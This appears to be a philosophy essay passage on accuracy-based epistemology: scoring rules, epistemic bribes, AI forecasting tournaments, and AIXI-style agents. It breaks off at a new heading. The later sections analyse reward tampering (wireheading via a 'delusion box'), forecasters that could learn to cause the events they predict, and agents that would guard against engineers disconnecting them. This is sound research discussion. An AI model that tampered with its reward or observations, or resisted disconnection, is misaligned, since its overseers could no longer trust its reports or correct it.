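If it rains, a credence of 0.8 in rain was more accurate than a credence of 0.7. An agent that has to trade accuracy on one question against accuracy on another also needs to know by how much. The Brier score and the logarithmic score both measure inaccuracy, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the credence that the agent gave to whatever happened. A credence of 0.7 in rain has a Brier score of 0.09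 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Its logarithmic scores in the same two cases are 0.36 and 1.20.

Suppose the agent's credence in rain is 0.7. It can calculate the expected penalty for that credence or any other. For a credence of 0.8, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. The last column below shows the expected penalty if the agent measures distance from the truth without squaring it.

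| Credence in rain | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the agent expects the lowest penalty from 0.7, the credence it actually has. Measures with this property are proper scoring rules. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If p is the agent's actual credence and x is the credence it is considering, the expected penalty is

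p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on x, and the second is zero only when x equals p.

The plain distance between a credence and the truth value is not a proper measure of inaccuracy. An agent that wanted to minimise it would become certain of anything it thought more likely than not. It could then no longer learn by conditionalization that it was wrong, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1.

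The two proper scores differ most over rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a credence of 0.01, another gives it 0.0001, and the event happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

Under a proper score, an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. This holds whether or not the credences are sensible. For example, a football referee who is certain that the linesmen have taken bribes could want only the truth and still see no reason to trust their flags.

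### Accuracy as a reason to follow Bayes

The Dutch book arguments for Bayesian rules rely on sure losses from bets, which do not matter to an agent that wants only accuracy. In "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism" (1998), the philosopher James Joyce argued that such an agent should still obey the laws of probability.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. These add up to 1.2, which breaks the laws. The agent could lower each by 0.1, to 0.7 and 0.3:

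| | Total Brier score if it rains | Total Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Credences 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| Credences 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The new credences are more accurate whether or not it rains, so the agent can see without looking outside that it should adopt them. Geometry shows why such an improvement is always possible when credences break the laws. If we plot the credence in rain against the credence in no rain, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the credences that obey the laws form the straight line between them. Moving from any point off that line to the nearest point on it brings the agent closer to both ends. Under the Brier score, no alternative to credences that obey the laws is more accurate in both cases.

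Joyce proved his result for every measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions, and the result depends heavily on those conditions. Plain distance does not meet them, and under it both pairs of credences above have a total penalty of 0.6 if it rains and 1.4 if it doesn't. A defender of the argument can reply that plain distance is a bad measure because it rewards unwarranted certainty. But someone who doubts that credences should be probabilities might suspect that choosing a measure to reward honestly stated probabilities assumes the conclusion.

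For learning, the corresponding result is in Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*. They proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximises expected accuracy. In outline, an agent about to make an observation chooses a plan, which assigns a set of credences qₑ to each possible result e. If I(qₑ, s) is the penalty for having those credences in state s, the expected penalty of the plan is

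Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) I(qₑ, s)

The agent can choose qₑ separately for each result, so it minimises the total by minimising each inner sum. Each inner sum is the expected penalty of qₑ for an agent whose credences are P(s | e). Since the score is proper, the expected penalty is lowest when qₑ is P(s | e), which is what conditionalization requires. The reasoning resembles Good's proof that free evidence is worth having.

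The expected accuracy of the referee who trusts the linesmen depends on the update rule. The referee starts with a credence of 0.1 that the player is offside, and the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. If the referee ignores the flag, the expected Brier score is 0.09. If the referee becomes certain of whatever the linesmen indicate, it is 0.01. Conditionalization gives a credence of about 0.92 after a flag and 0.001 after no flag, which lowers the expected score to 0.0092.

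So an agent that wants accuracy also has a reason to gather evidence. Any observation that uses no resources and might change its credence on a question lowers the penalty it expects on that question, even if nothing else depends on the answer. It would check the colour of the passer-by's umbrella, which a paperclip maximiser could ignore.

This agent still needs some way of choosing its questions. In *Desiring the Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, Piller says he is interested in truth but not in the entries in the phone book of Irkutsk, where he knows nobody. An agent that valued every truth equally might memorise phone books for ever. If it could drop questions and cared only about its average accuracy score, it would do best to drop the hard ones, since it expects no penalty on questions it is already certain about. Scientists avoid both problems by caring more about some questions than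 others, and a measure of accuracy does not provide that preference.

### Emily in the garden

Greaves and Wallace's result applies when an agent's credences don't affect the facts they are about. Hilary Greaves described what can happen when credences do affect those facts in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). Konek and Levinstein set out the case in full and calculate the scores in "The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory" (2017).

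Emily is walking in the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.5x of coming out. If she is certain that the child is there, each has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the grass is empty, all ten will come out.

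Emily has to have a credence about each of the eleven children. If she is certain that the child she sees is on the grass, she has no penalty for that child, but her best credence for each of the other ten is 1/2. That is 1/2 away from the truth whether or not the child comes out, so her penalty is 1/4 for each child and 2.5 in total. If she somehow lowers her credence in the child on the grass to 0, her penalty for that child is 1, but she can then be certain, correctly, that the other ten will come out, so her total penalty is also 1.

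For credences in between, the expected penalty is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

The expected penalty rises from x = 0 to x = 1, so it is highest at the credence that her evidence supports.

The result depends partly on the number of children in the summerhouse. Schwarz, in *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, restates the case with n of them. Under the Brier score, the penalty for believing the truth is then n/4 and the penalty for denying it is still 1, so denying it is better only if n is more than four. The logarithmic score gives outright denial an infinite penalty, but it doesn't remove the problem. With ten children, Emily could reduce her expected penalty from about 6.9 to 4.2 by lowering her credence in the child on the grass to between 0.05 and 0.06. Konek and Levinstein point out that, for any measure of accuracy, someone can invent a case in which the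 false belief scores better.

Emily can choose her false belief for its benefits, unlike Harry, who didn't know that his plane would crash. She knows what the children will do, so she can see in advance that she would be more accurate overall if she denied that the first child was there.

### Fitting beliefs to the world

Most people would say Emily is irrational if she takes this bribe. Greaves concluded that theories that explain rational belief as a means to accuracy cannot capture the ordinary idea of rationality. Konek and Levinstein try to save such theories by distinguishing the state of having certain credences from the act of adopting them.

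Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in her notes. Desires and beliefs have different directions of fit. Actions go well when they make the world match what the agent wants, and beliefs go well when they match the world.

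Konek and Levinstein agree that taking the bribe is the best action for Emily if she wants only accuracy. They compare it to building the Large Hadron Collider or reading a sister's diary, either of which might also lead to more accurate beliefs. But nobody is epistemically irrational for leaving the diary shut. For Konek and Levinstein, epistemic rationality concerns only the state that Emily ends up in. If she takes the bribe, she knows that there is a child on the grass, so she can see that being certain all eleven children are outside would be more accurate than her own credences. If she believes her eyes and has a credence of 1/2 that each of the other children is outside, she knows of no better credences for the situation she is in.

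The philosopher Jennifer Carr objected that this approach sometimes requires people to have less accurate credences than they could have had, so it no longer explains rational belief as a means to accuracy. Konek and Levinstein answer with a comparison to birthday presents. You could make sure your partner gets what she wants by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants is less certain to work, but it is the right way to choose a present. Similarly, rational belief is a means to accuracy that works by fitting beliefs to the world.

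Their treatment of an Emily who has taken the bribe has a weak point. If she really has a credence of 0 that there is a child on the grass, then by her own credences she has no errors. To explain why she should still prefer other credences, they add a principle that she should estimate accuracy by the chances she knows, even where her own credences differ from those chances. They admit that the principle is not fully general, because someone could construct a similar case in which the bribe rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

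Konek and Levinstein also accept that some situations leave no rational option. In one example, Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 1/2, and certain not to otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she ought to prefer a different one. They blame the situation rather than their theory, and note that practical decisions can also leave no rational option.

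Another defence rejects the adding up of true beliefs that makes the bribe attractive. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, considers Selim Berker's objection that truth-based theories of justification would have us sacrifice one belief for the sake of several others, much as a crude utilitarian would sacrifice one person to save several. Gélineau replies that a belief can be justified by being formed in a way that leads to truth, even if true beliefs are not goods that people should maximise. Looking is a good way to find out whether there is a child on the grass, and that could justify Emily's belief whatever happens to her other beliefs. Gélineau also argues that some norms of belief come from the proper working of the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs, not from the value of truth. If so, a machine could meet those norms just by working properly.

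These replies may rescue the theory of rational belief, but with accuracy as her only goal, Emily should still take the bribe if she can. A truth maintenance system that received "there is a child on the grass" as a premise would keep that sentence in its set of beliefs. It has no goals, so the children could not bribe it. In this case, a program with no interest in truth would follow the evidence better than Emily, who wants only accurate beliefs.

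### Whether Emily could do it

Emily may be unable to take the bribe, since people can't usually stop believing that a child is there while they are looking at it. In "Deciding to Believe", Bernard Williams argued that this inability comes from the nature of belief, whereas being unable to blush at will is just a limitation people happen to have. If Emily could decide to believe something, she could do so whether or not it was true, and she would know this. But to regard a state as a belief is to regard it as representing how things are, and she could hardly see it that way while knowing that she had adopted it regardless of how things are.

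Williams's argument covers only direct and fully conscious decisions. He allowed that a father whose son had almost certainly drowned might go to a hypnotist to believe that the boy was alive. The hypnotist would also have to make him forget the visit. Jonathan Bennett later imagined a community whose members could believe things at will if they immediately forgot doing so.

A machine might be able to write a new credence directly into its memory, without a hypnotist. But if its camera still showed the child, the next update would restore the old belief. To keep the false belief, the machine would have to stop looking at the grass or interfere with its own updating, and either could make it less accurate about other things. An agent that expects few such bribes and many ordinary questions would therefore have a reason to prevent itself from interfering with its updating. This reason supports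 a general policy, though, and a large enough bribe could outweigh it.

### Aims and standards

Williams summed up his view by saying that beliefs aim at truth, and philosophers have disagreed about what that means. David Velleman, whom Piller quotes, held that to believe something is to accept it "with the aim of thereby accepting a truth". This aim distinguishes believing from imagining, since someone who daydreams about winning the lottery also treats it as true for a while that she has won, but without aiming to accept a truth. Velleman thought the believer need not consciously intend this, as long as the systems that regulate her beliefs work towards truth.

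Nishi Shah argued that the connection comes from the concept of belief. Anyone who understands the concept and sees herself as forming a belief must accept that she should believe a thing only if it is true. His evidence was that when people ask themselves whether to believe that it is raining, they immediately find themselves asking whether it is raining. Shah's norm applies to people who can think about beliefs, so it doesn't imply that a dog, which presumably can't, has no beliefs.

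Piller accepts that true beliefs are correct and false ones incorrect, but doubts that this alone gives anyone a reason to do anything. The correct place for a right shoe is the right foot, but wearing it on the left may be a good idea if it amuses the children and doesn't hurt much. People usually wear shoes correctly because they want to walk in comfort, and in Piller's view they need true beliefs because they want to act well. He quotes Jane Heal, who said that matching beliefs to facts for its own sake is like making sure that every garden has a gnome and every gnome has a garden.

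A pursued aim is something an agent wants and tries to bring about, whereas a standard is a condition that makes a state correct or incorrect, whatever anyone wants. Anscombe's detective may be bored, paid by the hour and hoping the man buys margarine so that she can go home. Her note is wrong if it says "butter" and he bought margarine, even if she isn't pursuing truth.

If "belief aims at truth" describes a standard for beliefs, the standard applies to any system that has them, including a machine that wants only paperclips. The phrase then doesn't support the claim that belief revision requires wanting truth. Haugeland would reply that someone has to uphold the standard, but his account doesn't require every believer to do so.

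If the slogan describes an aim that the agent pursues, it matters exactly what the agent wants. William James distinguished two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors. Neither is enough alone, because an agent could miss no truths by believing everything, or avoid all errors by believing nothing. Many philosophers have therefore described an interest in truth as wanting to believe something if and only if it is true.

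Piller thinks that the "only if" part is a mistake. To want to believe something only if it is true is to want it to be true if you believe it. Once you notice that you believe it will rain, this desire gives you some reason to hope for rain. Yet someone who likes sunshine and expects rain is not usually consoled, even slightly, when she turns out to be right. When people do hope that the facts will match their beliefs, they want to be right, which is different from wanting the truth. A scientist who has defended a theory all his life may hope for an experiment to confirm it. If he wanted the truth, he would hope that the experiment was reliable and wouldn't mind which way it came out.

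Piller's example of an interest in truth is a patient waiting for a test result. Above all, she wants to be healthy. If she is healthy, she would rather believe that she is healthy, and if she is ill, she would rather believe that she is ill. But coming to believe that she is ill gives her no reason to want to be ill.

Emily's bribe works because she can satisfy a desire for her beliefs to match the facts by changing either one, and she changes the facts. Piller's correction would not by itself stop her. Suppose she wants only to believe, of each child who is outside, that the child is outside. If she believes what she sees, she is certain of one child and can only guess about the rest. If she takes the bribe, she has ten of the beliefs she wants and lacks one. To resist, she would have to refuse to give up accuracy about the first child for accuracy about the others, or count only accuracy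 that she gets by fitting her beliefs to the facts. An engineer building a truth-seeking machine would have to include one of these restrictions too.

### Machines that compete on accuracy

The existing systems most similar to this agent are AI systems that forecast events and compete for the best score. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), they typically consist of a general language model and a set of programs that help it research a question. They give probabilities in answer to questions such as who will win an election in Nepal.

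The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of tournaments to compare such systems with the best human forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so on a yes-or-no question a deficit of 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than one's opponent did. The results for the summer are in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of the ten best bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals:

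| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Most bots were worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

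Other comparisons also put the best AI systems level with or ahead of the best people. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines, humans came first and second and an AI system came third. A bot was leading the unfinished summer Cup on 20 August, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the exact order. In November Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

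A competition only measures accuracy, but developers can also train a system on its scores, making forecasts like its better ones more likely. Because the score is proper, this training favours probabilities that match the evidence over bold guesses. Ordinary training on text works on the same principle. The resulting system tends to give accurate probabilities on questions like those it trained on. But this training need not make the system want accuracy, just as natural selection didn't make people want as many descendants as possible. The system might come to want accuracy, come to want a high score, or simply have good forecasting habits, and the tournament results are equally compatible with all three.

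The details of the scoring also affect what a system learns. Rewarding only first place would encourage exaggeration, because extreme forecasts make both very good and very bad totals more likely. And a score can reward only forecasts that someone can check. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Nobody can score that forecast directly if the Democrats lose. Yet conditionalization depends on conditional credences like this one, which a system must have before the evidence arrives.

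Forecasts that influence events raise the same problem as the garden case. Suppose a system publishes its credence that a bank will collapse, and depositors react so strongly that the chance of a collapse becomes the published figure. A forecast of 0.5 would have an expected Brier score of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would come true and score zero. Training on these scores would teach the system to be certain, and perhaps to cause collapses. Developers can avoid this by training on questions settled before the system answers, since its forecasts cannot then affect the outcomes.

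## The delusion box: a reward-seeking agent that can alter what it observes

A system that earns points for accurate forecasts may find it easier to cause events than to predict them, and easier still to tamper with the display that shows its points. AIXI, the standard example of an agent whose updating is as good as theory allows, is a useful starting point for working out which agents would have a reason to do this. It is a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis, updates by Bayes' rule and acts only to gain reward.

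### A prior over every computable world

AIXI's beliefs come from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Bayes' rule needs a starting credence for each hypothesis but does not supply one. Solomonoff used all the computer programs that could have produced the data as his hypotheses. A program of ℓ bits starts with the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight, but complicated ones still start above zero.

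Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints "01" five times and then only ones. If the first is 20 bits long and the second is 30, the first has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight. Both fit the data, so an agent that considered only these two should be 99.9 per cent confident that the next digit is 0. If a 1 arrives instead, the agent discards the first program.

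Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the prior probability of some data x as

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. If the data come from any computable process, predictions based on M converge on the correct ones. They do so quickly. If someone who knew the process would make E errors on average, the number of extra errors grows only in proportion to the square root of E.

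This prior removes two weaknesses of ordinary Bayesian agents. It gives every computable hypothesis a credence above zero, so a referee who used it could not be certain that the linesmen had taken bribes. An astronomer who used it in 1860 would already have given some credence to a program that calculates Mercury's orbit by Einstein's theory.

But no computer can calculate M. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that one could. A short program could then use M to generate a sequence, printing 0 whenever M gives 1 the higher probability, and 1 otherwise. M would give each digit a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the first t digits would be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But a program of fixed length generates the sequence, so M must give the first t digits at least some fixed positive probability, however large t is, which is a contradiction.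 A computer can approach M by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it cannot determine how close it is.

### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff's theory. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice of action at step k in one line, which in shortened notation is

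aₖ = arg maxₐ Σₑ … maxₐ Σₑ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here m is the last step of the agent's life, and r stands for the reward at each step. Each maxₐ ranges over the actions available at one step, and each Σₑ over the observations and rewards that might follow. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Take a possible future. Find every program that would output the agent's whole history of observations and rewards, followed by that future, given the agent's actions. Add up the weights of these programs.
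2. Multiply this total by the sum of the rewards in that future.
3. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, sum over everything the agent might receive, and assume that it will choose the action with the highest result.
4. On reaching the present, take the action with the highest result.

The agent learns because a program drops out of the sum as soon as it disagrees with what has happened.

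Shane Legg and Hutter also defined a measure of intelligence: the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, though *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. Programmers can build rough approximations of AIXI, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

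### A perfect updater that never finds out

AIXI can keep a false belief forever. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, ran a simplified version of the agent in small mazes, where it lost a point per step for moving and one square, the dispenser, often gave it 100. In one run, the agent began almost certain that the squares next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It would lose only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there until the run ended, although the maze contained no traps.

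The agent was not certain that the traps existed, so evidence could have changed its mind. A referee who thinks the linesmen are probably dishonest will see video replays whatever he does, but this agent had to step on a square to get evidence. Good's theorem doesn't justify that step, because it assumes that gathering evidence has no downside, and the agent thought it might land in a trap. Given the agent's own credences, waiting was the right decision.

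Leike and Hutter explain that an agent with Solomonoff's prior learns how much reward its own behaviour brings, but does not generally learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Hutter's formula also does not specify which programming language to use when measuring the length of programs, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a bad enough prior, AIXI never comes to act optimally.

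One remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence in it, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Eventually it will act as if there were no traps. In Aslanides's ordinary mazes this was an inefficient way to search, because the agent kept walking to places that had no dispenser. But it shows that an agent can explore without valuing knowledge.

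### Four agents and a box

An agent that can control its own senses poses a different problem from those AIXI's designers might hope to solve with a better prior or more exploration. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and can replace any observation with another. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box for rewriting what comes back. At first the box changes nothing. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists.

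They compared four agents that learn in the same way and want different things.

| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Yes, to show the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, as soon as possible | Yes, to show success |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Yes, to show something predictable |
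| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently |

A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can use the box to set that reward to the maximum. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that P is the agent's credence that the box exists, and that the agent expects to average 0.6 per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world that has no box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71.

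The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations meet some condition, and the value of success halves with each step it takes. Suppose a harbour system's goal is to see all the boats safely moored. Bringing them in takes hours, but programming the box to show a picture of them all safely moored takes almost no time and meets the same condition.

The prediction-seeking agent would also use the box, which is more surprising because its goal is to predict correctly. The world is complicated, and the agent would make many mistakes while learning to predict it. If it programs the box to show zeros forever, it can predict every observation perfectly. It makes its predictions accurate by changing what it observes, much as Emily could make her beliefs more accurate by changing how many children came out to play in the garden.

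The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from observations it wrote itself. Those observations don't help it work out which of many possible worlds lies behind the box, so it has a reason to leave the box off and observe the world directly. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They describe their reasoning about all four agents as arguments, which are less rigorous than proofs.

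Aslanides saw the reward-seeking result in a maze, with an agent that could plan six steps ahead. The agent searched normally for the dispenser until it came within six steps of a square that would alter its senses, then went straight to that square. After that, every observation carried the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful again.

Researchers call such tampering wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box an exact analogy to that experiment for a reward-seeking agent. Wireheading differs from most of the cheating that developers see in AI systems. When a game-playing program circles endlessly to collect points, the points are counted correctly, but the designers chose the wrong thing to reward.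 *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves "wireheading" for interference with the measurement itself, which a better choice of score would not prevent.

### Blind without being mistaken

"Delusion" is a misleading name here, because none of these agents has to believe anything false. The reward-seeking agent knows that the box produces its high reward, since it programmed the box. It needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The prediction-seeking agent replaces all its observations, but it can still conditionalize correctly. A row of zeros from the box is equally likely whether the harbour is full or empty, so it should not change the agent's credences about the harbour.

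Both agents therefore update correctly on what they see, but their motives remove their reason to look at the world. Good's theorem doesn't apply to them, because it covers agents that care about what happens in the world and use observations to make better choices, while these agents value the observations themselves.

An agent that has switched on the box may still need true beliefs about some things. Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not "take drugs", because an early death would deprive it of later rewards. Ring and Orseau examined this by letting the environment rewrite the agent's program. The only threat to a reward-seeking agent using the box is then that something will alter the agent. In a simplified case, they argue, the best plan for this agent is the same as for one that wants only to survive. It would stop caring whether boats sank, but it would want to know about power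 cuts and engineers who might disconnect the box.

The prediction-seeking agent is in a worse position. It must also avoid being altered, but it has to observe the world to notice threats, and this brings back the prediction errors it used the box to avoid.

### Agents that want information

Orseau (2011) objected in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that AIXI depends on a teacher to supply its rewards, and proposed the knowledge-seeking agent, whose only goal is to explore its world. It comes closer than any of the others to having a final interest in truth. But the first version was flawed because it valued observations it had thought improbable, and random noise is always improbable.

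Suppose a screen shows one of 16 patterns at random every second, and a closed door leads to one of two equally likely rooms. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

| Observation | Uncertainty about what it will show | Expected information about the world |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Opening the door | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A test of which room it is, right 90 per cent of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

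An agent that seeks uncertain observations would watch the screen forever. Aslanides built a similar trap, a square that produced random observations. Two agents of this kind stayed beside it and stopped exploring.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrects the flaw by having the agent seek the quantity in the last column, the expected change in its credences. The new agent ignores noise. The paper also proves that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI generally doesn't. After 200 steps in Aslanides's standard maze, it had visited 98.8 per cent of the reachable squares on average, compared with 87 and 73 per cent for the two agents that sought uncertainty.

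The agent sought only information that would help it distinguish between its hypotheses. In another set of runs, Aslanides gave it hypotheses that differed only about where the single dispenser was. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and visited only 77 per cent of the maze on average.

An agent that seeks only information also has no incentive to do other tasks well. Tor Lattimore therefore designed BayesExp, an agent that seeks reward but explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Leike and Hutter explain that, under some conditions on how the agent discounts future reward, it has a guarantee that AIXI lacks: in any computable environment, the average gap between the reward it can expect and the most any agent could expect shrinks to zero.

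This guarantee does not show that good belief revision needs an interest in truth for its own sake. It depends on enough exploration of the right kind, which a designer can supply with a rule about when to explore. The case for a knowledge-seeking agent is stronger with the delusion box, where it is the only one of Ring and Orseau's four agents that keeps observing the real environment.

### Judging by the world-model

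An agent could also avoid the box by wanting something in the world instead of something in its observations. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a reason to doubt that a reward-seeking agent would come to want this by itself once it worked out that the reward stood for safe boats. The paper argues that an agent that learns its goal from a signal can never separate the message from what the message is about. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, and "no observation can refute that".

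Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes specifying the agent's goal directly. The agent first learns a model of the world and then judges how well things are going from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He wants them to be happy, and although he can't see them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy this desire, because it would change what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs. His method has to take account of the agent's actions as well as its observations, since a picture of a full harbour is evidence that the harbour is full if the box is off, but not if the agent told the box to show it.

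In the first worked example, the agent scores a point whenever it matches the position of a hidden switch. It can see two other switches, and all three follow a pattern, so it can work out the position of the hidden one. At each step, the pattern has a 1 per cent chance of slipping. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but it would then miss any slips, and after 69 steps the chance of at least one would be about 50 per cent. The agent chooses not to overwrite its observations because its expected score depends on how accurately it can estimate the hidden switch's position.

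*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows more generally that AIXI does not need reward. A designer can instead assign a value to each possible history of actions and observations. A best policy still exists as long as these values are continuous, which roughly means that the very distant future has little effect on them.

Hibbard acknowledges that he gives only two examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents would refuse the box. He also acknowledges that if the switches always followed their pattern, an agent that had learned it would have no reason to keep looking. The most serious difficulty is that a designer has to describe the goal before the agent has built its world-model. If the description is "John Smith is healthy", the agent must later find something in its model that fits, and it might find nothing or several things.

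Belief revision makes this harder, because the agent may later replace the part of its model that the description fitted. Suppose its goal is to protect all 41 islands in a bay, and it then discovers that the bay has no definite number of islands. Its new beliefs are better, but they don't determine what it should protect. An agent that valued its old goal enough might have a reason to avoid the discovery.

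### How desires choose the evidence

Even without a delusion box, people have some control over what they observe. Steven Byrnes, in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), argues that desires distort human beliefs through this control, and that brain-like AI would have the same weakness. In his theory, the brain contains a world-model that learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors. A separate system learns from reward which thoughts and actions to repeat. It gives each thought a valence, roughly how appealing the thought is, and the brain tends to drop unappealing thoughts.

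The first system, the world-model, learns from its errors regardless of what the person wants. Someone who opens a wallet hoping to find it full of cash, and sees that it isn't, believes that it isn't. But the second system controls where the person looks and what they attend to, so it selects the data from which the first one learns. Byrnes imagines someone who would like to believe that socialists tend to be violent. That person can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about how they were chosen. The world-model will then learn from those stories that socialists tend to be violent.

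An ideal Bayesian could not deceive itself in this way. It would know what it had searched for, and the search would turn up 50 such stories whether socialists were unusually violent or unusually peaceful, so the stories would hardly change its credence. It could avoid evidence and stay ignorant, as the prediction-seeking agent does, but it could not plan a search that it expected to raise its credence. Byrnes's reader ends up with a false belief because the world-model updates on the selected stories as if they were a fair sample.

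Desires also affect which possibilities people think of. Byrnes gives the example of working out how to open a coconut. The thought of the open coconut is appealing, so the person keeps searching until they find a plan. By contrast, an engineer looking for ways her new widget could fail has to keep thinking about something unpleasant, because failure would be embarrassing and mean a lot of work. She will be tempted to stop early. This is why organisations often give the job to a red team, a separate group whose task is to find faults and who are pleased when they do.

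Byrnes thinks confirmation bias follows from the same mechanism. If people find it unpleasant to doubt a belief, and have learned that taking good objections seriously leads to doubt, the objections become unpleasant too, and they won't read them. The bias is weaker when mistakes soon hurt the person who makes them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they will get wet, but political mistakes seldom have consequences for the person who makes them. A paperclip maximiser built like a brain would presumably have accurate beliefs about its machines and less reliable ones about remote matters, even when these affected production.

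Byrnes describes a second way that desires can affect beliefs. He thinks the brain treats valence as one more sense and uses it to sort things into categories. For example, someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology may sincerely feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. Sorting this way isn't always a mistake, because good qualities often go together, and a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres. One reader of his post doubted that the brain needs valence as an input for this purpose. If Byrnes is right, though, people's motives can affect how they interpret evidence as well as which evidence they look for.

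### Making self-criticism attractive

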